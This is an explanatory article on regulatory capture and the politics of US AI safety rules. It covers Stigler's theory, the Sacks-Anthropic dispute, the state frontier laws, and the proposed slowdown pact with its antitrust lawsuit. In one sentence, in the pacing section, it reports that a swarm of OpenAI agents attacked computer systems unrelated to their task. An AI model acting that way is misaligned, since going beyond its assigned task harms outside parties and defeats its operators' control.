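# Political influence on US AI safety policy: regulatory capture, White House advisers and the motives behind safety rules

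## What regulatory capture means and who makes AI rules in the United States

AI safety policy in the United States consists of executive orders, government tests, state laws and voluntary company commitments. It is meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. The companies that train those models, known as frontier developers, have a large stake in the rules. The officials who write the rules do too, because they have allies and enemies in the industry. These interests have led to two opposing accusations of improper influence.

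Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, figures in both. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Eight months later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and suspicion fell on the government instead. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the order looked from Anthropic's side like an overreaction at best, and at worst like one more step in a campaign to punish the company. The administration blamed Anthropic's own "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump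 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Sacks accused a company of using safety as a cover for steering its regulators. Critics of the June 2026 order accuse the government of using safety as a pretext, meaning a stated reason for an official act that is not the real reason. Both accusations involve a hidden motive, but they need different evidence.

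### Stigler's theory and the airlines

In the plain version that the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, gives, capture happens when officials end up serving the companies they are supposed to govern. The modern theory goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

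Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry might use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. He reasoned that cash would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He thought voters would reject such schemes in a direct and informed vote, but they can't hold a referendum on every rule, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

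The standard case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly between states. Between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote, the board had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier). Established airlines such as American and Delta had an interest in keeping new competitors out.

Some of Stigler's other evidence is clearer. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck wear the road faster, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways. Most cases are less clear. When Stigler compared truck weight limits across the states, he found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less, but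 also where the roads were better. The limits therefore reflected both private interests and a public reason. The biggest firms didn't always gain the most, either. The smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

### A stricter test

Stigler thought analysts should infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will always succeed.

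Their own definition is narrower. Regulation is captured when it bends, again and again, away from what serves the public and towards what serves the firms it governs, and when those firms meant this to happen and worked to bring it about. Anyone who alleges it should be able to do three things:

- offer a defeasible account of the public interest, that is, one stated clearly enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
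- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one workable measure is the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By that measure, an agency that moves away from its statute and towards the industry's wishes may be captured. This is of limited use for frontier AI, because Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of these models. Critics of AI rules therefore have to give their own account of the public interest and defend it, and that account has to cover more than harm to startups.

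The third requirement explains why a rule that benefits a company is not necessarily captured. Suppose a law makes every frontier developer test its models for dangerous abilities before release. A company that already employs a testing team will gain, because it can comply more cheaply than a new rival. It would gain whether its lobbyists had drafted the law for that purpose or legislators had never spoken to it and simply thought the danger was real. Carpenter and Moss list other explanations for a firm's gain, including coincidence, error, bureaucratic drift and a rule that serves the public and benefits the firm as a by-product. Lobbying doesn't prove capture either, since a company can lobby for a good rule.

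Evidence of motive has the same weakness. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. Establishing whether the prediction came true requires evidence about the commission itself.

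Even the airline case falls short of their standard, though they think it comes closer than any other American example. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulators generally favoured the firms they oversaw. Yet they conclude that proof of the airlines' intent and action "remains elusive". They admit that such a strict standard may cause analysts to miss real capture. This is a serious problem in AI policy, where much of the persuasion happens in private and an accusation that fails the test may still be true.

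Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. They call it weak when industry influence has made a rule less useful, but the rule still does more good than harm. A weakly captured safety test is worth repairing because people would be less safe without it.

Stigler described rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think much recent capture is instead "corrosive", meaning that firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. One tool is preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. Their example is the federal banking regulators who overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. They also discuss cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions through long contact with it, perhaps without noticing.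 Firms unite more easily behind deregulation, which cuts costs for all of them, than behind entry barriers, which would hurt some of them. In a later chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter add that the older account of incumbents securing entry barriers is less and less accurate today.

The same test therefore applies to AI developers that ask for strict rules and to those that ask the federal government to override state rules.

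### Political control

A president who orders an agency to change course has not captured it in this sense. Elected officials are supposed to direct agencies, and sometimes their interference helps end capture. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* draws on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk to describe how politicians used oversight hearings to attack the regulators' protectionism, and how reformers such as the economist Alfred Kahn took over the board. Carpenter and Moss likewise think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elected bodies than when an agency does it alone.

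This legitimacy has limits, because Congress grants a power for a purpose. An official who uses an export-control power to settle a quarrel is not serving that purpose, however large the president's majority. CyberScoop quoted one complaint about the June 2026 order that political appointees in the White House were making decisions in place of experts, and that companies were "left guessing on how to comply". The objection to appointees is weak by itself, because they answer to an elected president. The objection about compliance is stronger, because without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the government would treat another company the same way.

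Political control and capture can also overlap. If a company's allies have influence with the president, a presidential order may be how the industry gets the policy it wants.

### Who can make or block AI rules

The president acts mainly by executive order, which instructs federal agencies. An order cannot put new duties on a private company unless a statute already gives the president that authority, and it cannot cancel a state law by itself. Both limits have shaped President Trump's orders. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), the order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

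White House advisers argue over what goes into such orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). In October 2026 Trump assigned the problem to a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force has 120 days to complete its work and can only make recommendations.

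The Commerce Department reviews AI models and administers export controls. It houses the government's testing centre, which was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and, since autumn 2026, CAISSI. The centre has no power to stop a release. Curi found that reviews run within the department have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies take part in these reviews by choice. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, bind a company at once. The summary of *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), an analysis by a former National Security Council lawyer, calls their use against a commercial AI model "unprecedented".

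The Pentagon writes no general rules for AI companies, but it has a great deal of leverage over them as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful, then sought to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that in two federal courts, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview in which Michael has since described export controls as a way to rein in AI labs. Another department, not the Pentagon, issues those controls.

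Congress has the broadest authority. It can impose binding duties on every developer, preempt state laws, and create or close an agency. On frontier safety, it has mostly asked questions. On 18 June 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Department about the Anthropic order. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, lists what they requested, including the department's legal authority and its technical evaluations. One signatory, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, had published a package of proposed AI rules that month.

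States also make AI rules. California and New York have laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A governor can block a bill, and a court can suspend a state law or a federal order.

Since September 2026 the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of ordinary government oversight. Voluntary commitments do not fit easily into the theory of capture, because there is no regulation to capture. But if companies had sought them to avoid a binding law that would have served the public better, that would seem to be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

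### Dated outline, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, give the Biden White House voluntary commitments on testing and security.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an order that requires developers of the largest models to report safety-test results.
- November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier-model safety.
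- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce renames the institute CAISI.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 14 October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
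- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
- February 2026: Hegseth moves against Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release review.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce issues its export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- Around 1 July 2026: the administration lifts the controls after Anthropic agrees to more safeguards, according to Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.
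- 29 September 2026: leading companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, covered.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the task force under Clayton.
- 19 October 2026: Stan reports Michael's remark that export controls can keep AI labs in line.

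## How safety rules can favour the largest AI companies

The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines by refusing to license new ones. No federal agency licenses AI developers, so critics who think safety rules protect the biggest developers have described four other mechanisms. Compliance may cost small companies more in proportion to their size. Having to get approval before release may keep newcomers out. Companies that give their models away may be unable to meet some requirements. And the leading companies may agree to slow down together, which would save them much of the expense of competing.

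### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule doesn't depend on the size of the company. Someone has to write the safety plan, run the tests, pay the auditor and answer the regulator's letters. Suppose this work costs $2 million a year. A company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02%.

The rule still costs the large company $2 million, so the company gains only if the profit it keeps because rivals stay away or stay small exceeds that amount. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in 1983 and called it raising rivals' costs. If the large company earns 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it breaks even once the rule saves it about $6.7 million in sales, which is less than 0.07% of its revenue. The rule can therefore easily pay for itself if it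 deters a competitor, but if it deters nobody, the large company loses money even when the burden is proportionally heavier on smaller companies.

A company with $10 million in revenue rarely trains a frontier model. More often it buys access to one and builds a product on top. A serious rival to Anthropic or OpenAI needs far more money. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip would need about 70 million hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Another $2 million for compliance would add 1.4%, which is unlikely to deter an investor willing to put up $140 million.

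The $2 million figure is invented, and real figures are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that setting up a quality-management system from nothing under the planned EU AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. These estimates are for companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Frontier developers would also have to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, which could cost much more. But even $10 million in compliance costs would add only about 7% to the cost of the training run above.

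### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups never had to meet for the Baptists to give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban that the bootleggers also wanted to keep.

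Yandle's model explains who backs a law, but it doesn't show whether Sunday drinking did any harm. A legislator who learned that bootleggers backed the law would still need to find that out.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he has a financial interest in lighter rules. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. For example, a liquor shop that wants to open on Sundays can support people who oppose Sunday closing laws because they care about liberty.

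AI doesn't fit the model neatly, because the same person can play both parts. Dario Amodei may believe everything he writes about AI's dangers and also run a company that would profit from the rules he proposes. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson points out that the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund groups that campaign on AI risk. That overlap is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't show whether Tallinn's worry about AI led to his investment or resulted from it.

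The details of a rule are often better evidence. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler studied a federal air-pollution standard for new coal-fired power stations. The standard required operators to remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke, whatever coal they burned. Plants that used clean western coal therefore had to install expensive scrubbers too. This removed much of their reason to buy it, so producers of dirty eastern coal kept their customers. A simple cap on sulphur would have cleaned the air for less. The extra cost protected an industry and did little for public health, which shows how a regulation with a good purpose can also serve bootleggers.

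### The accusation of October 2025

Sacks made his charge of fear-mongering in reply to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work. Clark had just published an essay that compared powerful AI systems to mysterious creatures and argued that some fear of them was appropriate. Sacks added that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. The claim about startups is useful because anyone can check it against the laws.

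Sacks's charge against Anthropic has a reasonable case behind it. Anthropic already has the testing team that such laws call for, and if many states pass their own versions, it can hire lawyers for each of them while a startup can't. Some state laws also reach small companies. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, covered developers of almost any size whose systems help decide who gets a job or a loan. But to support the charge, Sacks would have to connect Anthropic with laws that reach small companies, and the laws on frontier safety are much narrower.

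Clark said he found the attack perplexing, because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and noted that California's new law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

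The argument about customers is sound but limited. Anthropic wants more companies to build products on Claude, but it has no such reason to want more companies that train competing models, and those are the ones an incumbent would try to keep out. Amodei's written proposals have at least been consistent about sparing small firms. Lawfare observed that in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeatedly urged legislators to reduce the burden on young companies that don't work at the frontier. But a stated wish is weak evidence, and the exemption he cited is set by statute.

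### What the California and New York laws require

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and only they face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

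Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A company that buys access to other developers' models and builds products on them has none of these duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

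The switch from spending to revenue matters for the capture argument because a well-funded startup can easily spend $100 million on training before it has any customers. The original New York test would have imposed the full set of duties on such a startup, while the amended test exempts it until its annual revenue reaches $500 million.

With these thresholds in place, most of the simple cost argument fails. The $10 million company in the example pays nothing. The smallest company with the full set of duties has revenue just above $500 million, so a $2 million bill would be 0.4% of its revenue. That is 20 times the share that a $10 billion company pays, but it seems very unlikely to decide who competes. The law also puts its costs on incumbents and mostly spares newcomers, which is the opposite of what a company seeking an advantage from regulation would want, so incumbents can't easily meet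 the condition for a gain.

The argument still holds in part, because the laws can shift costs among the largest companies. Anthropic could gain an advantage over an equally rich rival that has no testing team yet. But the losers would be companies the size of Meta, and a legislator might think the law was meant to make them catch up. Thresholds can also go out of date. If computing gets 30% cheaper every year, the $140 million training run will cost about $24 million after five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. The revenue test will still exempt small companies from the heavier duties, as long as legislators don't change it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, and the industry could use that review to ask quietly for changes.

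Erickson writes that if Congress creates an approval process "keyed to model size", Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups won't. His threshold is a hurdle that companies must get over before they can do business, whereas the threshold in SB 53 marks where duties begin, and a company below it may release what it likes. His warning would apply to a system of licences, but not to the state laws.

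### Approval before release

A disclosure law lets a developer release a model as soon as it has published the required documents, while a licensing law makes it wait for official approval. The wait can cost far more than the paperwork. If approval takes six months, an established developer can keep selling its current model, but a startup with one unreleased model and running costs of $5 million a month would spend $30 million before its first sale.

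An exemption for small companies helps less here, because it protects only startups that never try to match the leaders. A startup that does try has to build a model powerful enough to need approval, so it meets the barrier just as it becomes a real competitor. Exempting it anyway because it has little revenue would be hard to justify if the danger comes from the model's abilities.

In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly legislation moves compared with AI. Its central proposal is that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous AI, and he thought even more aggressive regulation might be necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Of everything Anthropic has proposed, this power comes closest to what Stigler described.

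Approval systems differ, however. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that an aircraft is safe to fly, and any number of manufacturers may apply. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether a route needed another airline, and airlines already on the route could argue that it didn't. An AI regulator that applied published safety criteria, met a deadline and gave competitors no say in each other's cases would be more like the FAA. It could still be slow, and large developers would still know its staff better than newcomers. But nobody could use it to block a safe model on the grounds that the market already had enough models.

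### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run one of these open-weight models on their own computers, change it, and remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the model or see how people use it. A law that required every developer to monitor misuse, or to shut a model down on command, would therefore effectively ban publishing weights, while only inconveniencing companies that keep theirs private.

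Closed developers would profit from such a ban, because a free model limits what they can charge for a slightly better one. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose. He puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and expects them to catch up unless the federal government prevents it. Meta's revenue is far above any threshold, so an exemption for small developers would not help Meta or the startups that rely on its free models.

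SB 53 largely leaves developers free to publish their models' weights. It contains no shutdown requirement, and its requirement that large developers describe how they protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights. A stricter law would force a harder choice between preserving open models' value to startups and keeping models under control, because the same features make open models both useful and hard to control. People who sincerely fear misuse and companies that sell closed models could both want to restrict open ones. Ackerman and Hassler's comparison applies here. If a law restricted only models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, each refusal would have a safety reason, whereas a blanket restriction would also remove harmless competitors.

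### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The most serious dispute so far concerns an agreement among the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

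The plan has three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

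Two passages in Amodei's essay help his accusers. He asks governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment that Anthropic has already made, just as a company would if it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. He also writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company ahead was Anthropic, which had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to the industry policing itself.

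Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired PCAST, replied within a day. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he rejected their requests, saying they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

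The cartel accusation has a sound economic basis. Two developers might each spend $5 billion on a new model because the other is doing so, and end up with the same market share as before. If they agreed to wait, each could put off spending the $5 billion and keep selling its existing model, but customers would wait longer for a better one. The delay would help in an industry with such heavy losses. Erickson estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025.

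A sincere safety agreement would have the same structure as one meant to limit competition. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to less careful rivals, so even one that fears its own models has a reason to insist that others slow down too. The companies' incentives are therefore not enough to tell which kind of agreement this is. Its terms and the companies' conduct would be better evidence. A delay that ends when a model passes a safety test restrains competition less than one that runs for a fixed number of months, and a company that cut its safety spending during the delay would have trouble justifying the delay on safety grounds.

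### Antitrust law and the slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. But companies may lobby together for a law that hurts their competitors, even if that is their aim, as the Supreme Court held in 1961 in a case truckers had brought against the railroads. Most attempts at regulatory capture are therefore legal. A private agreement to compete less may still be illegal, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, when a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

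Carmakers provide an uncomfortable precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American manufacturers of agreeing years earlier not to compete in developing pollution controls. They had presented their patent-sharing arrangement as a public service. The case was settled without a trial. Amodei wants to delay the abilities that make safety improvements necessary, rather than a safety improvement itself, as the alleged pact did. But in both cases competitors asked the public to trust an agreement about how fast to innovate.

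Amodei was aware of the legal risk. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated the discussions, and that companies would need a narrow waiver for some of them. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption. The following day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

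The plaintiffs built their case from press reports and the executives' public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to proceed anyway as evidence of intent. Companies trying to fix a market usually do it in secret, so the defendants' openness counts somewhat in their favour on motive. It helps them much less on the legal question of whether they made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

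The lawsuit also exposes a weakness in Sacks's advice. Any company may slow down on its own, but he suggested that the companies agree to do so together, and the plaintiffs are seeking triple damages for that kind of agreement. A win for them would support Amodei's claim that his plan needs a waiver, while a ruling that the conduct was lawful would support Sacks's claim that it doesn't.

How much a waiver would favour the largest AI companies depends on what it covers. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 to let AI companies share information about threats. In 2015, Congress gave companies similar protection for sharing data about cyberattacks. Two developers that warn each other about a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, can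 still compete as hard as before. A waiver that let them agree on the pace of development would favour them much more.

Several critics of the companies want more regulation and object only to the companies helping to write it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and set out their own plan for organising safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to deny the need for rules, but wouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who are very worried about AI also criticise Amodei, so they aren't taking instructions from the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

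Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel of AI companies would hold together, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join and technology executives are used to fighting each other. A single large company that refused to slow down could take the others' customers. Stigler thought industries turned to the state because it can force such companies to comply.

Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Companies that obeyed a speed limit set by statute would have much less to fear from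 antitrust law. Whether the limit favoured the leader would depend on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on an ability scale and a rival's scores 90. If no company may gain more than five points a year, the rival can't catch up unless the leader improves by less than the limit allows. If the limit applies only to models above 100, the rival can catch up in months while only the leader is held back.

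### Audits and liability

Erickson's best argument is that the audits Anthropic prefers favour large companies, because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot. Liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, grows with what the product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a startup. He complains that Amodei's essay asks for audits and leaves liability out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, similarly asked why AI companies should be rewarded with an antitrust exemption for warning about their own products, and proposed making them liable instead.

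Audit costs aren't entirely fixed, since a company that releases more models has more to test, and an exemption for small developers spares startups the expense. The argument that audits favour large companies is therefore stronger against a rule without exemptions. A large company that was confident in its own safety might be expected to accept both audits and liability.

But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). If a startup with $50 million in assets releases a model that helps someone do $10 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most $50 million from it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Lawsuits also fail when nobody can prove what caused the harm, which may often be the case when an attacker has used an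 AI model in secret. Shavell concluded that safety rules work better than liability where harm could exceed a company's assets or escape a lawsuit, and catastrophic misuse of AI could do both.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with Hawley that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objects to people who treat liability as an argument against regulation, including the investor Joe Lonsdale, whose interview on the subject Sacks had promoted. Marcus quotes the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who replied to Sacks that someone would still have to pass new laws for AI or work out how existing ones apply to it. The European Union has chosen both liability and regulation. From 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means victims need not prove the maker was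 careless. Its AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks.

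## What AI companies have lobbied for, paid for and signed

If the biggest AI companies had designed safety rules to keep rivals out, one would expect them to have asked for those rules, lobbied for them and helped elect people who would pass them. Anthropic has done some of this. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have mostly tried to stop the rules, soften them or have the federal government set them instead of the states.

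AI companies' record bears on two theories of regulatory capture. Sacks and Andreessen hold that incumbents want strict rules because they deter newcomers (the barrier theory). Many academics and campaigners argue instead that the industry has mainly succeeded in getting weak rules, voluntary rules or no rules (the weak-rules theory). Carpenter and Moss would call this outcome corrosive capture.

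### Positions on the main proposals

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. His proposal fits the barrier theory better than most statements by AI executives, because the head of the leading company was asking for the control over entry that Stigler predicted industries would seek, although he wanted to spare small startups.

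OpenAI's later conduct fits the theory badly. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a much milder bill. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Proposed it | Asked for mandatory testing and audits | Preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency | Its chief AI scientist campaigned against it | Opposed |
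| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | Asked for exemptions, then welcomed the law | Endorsed | Its trade groups opposed it | Called the signed law a positive step | Objected to a state regulating how developers build models |
| RAISE Act (New York), 2025 | Supported the signed version | Criticised an early version, supported the signed one | Its trade groups opposed it | An alliance it belongs to opposed it | Its founders funded a campaign against the sponsor |
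| Preemption of state laws, 2025 | In favour | Opposed a ten-year moratorium, wanted a federal standard | In favour | In favour | In favour |

SB 1047 is the most informative row because the bill passed the legislature and only the governor's veto stopped it. A company gives up nothing by supporting an idea that Congress may never take up, but this bill could have bound companies within months. It would have made the largest developers write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. If the barrier theory were right, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, but all three opposed it.

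Anthropic's motives are harder to classify. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Legislators accepted several of the changes. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for a weaker regulator. The amendments give some support to the weak-rules theory, although Anthropic's later support for the bill counts against it.

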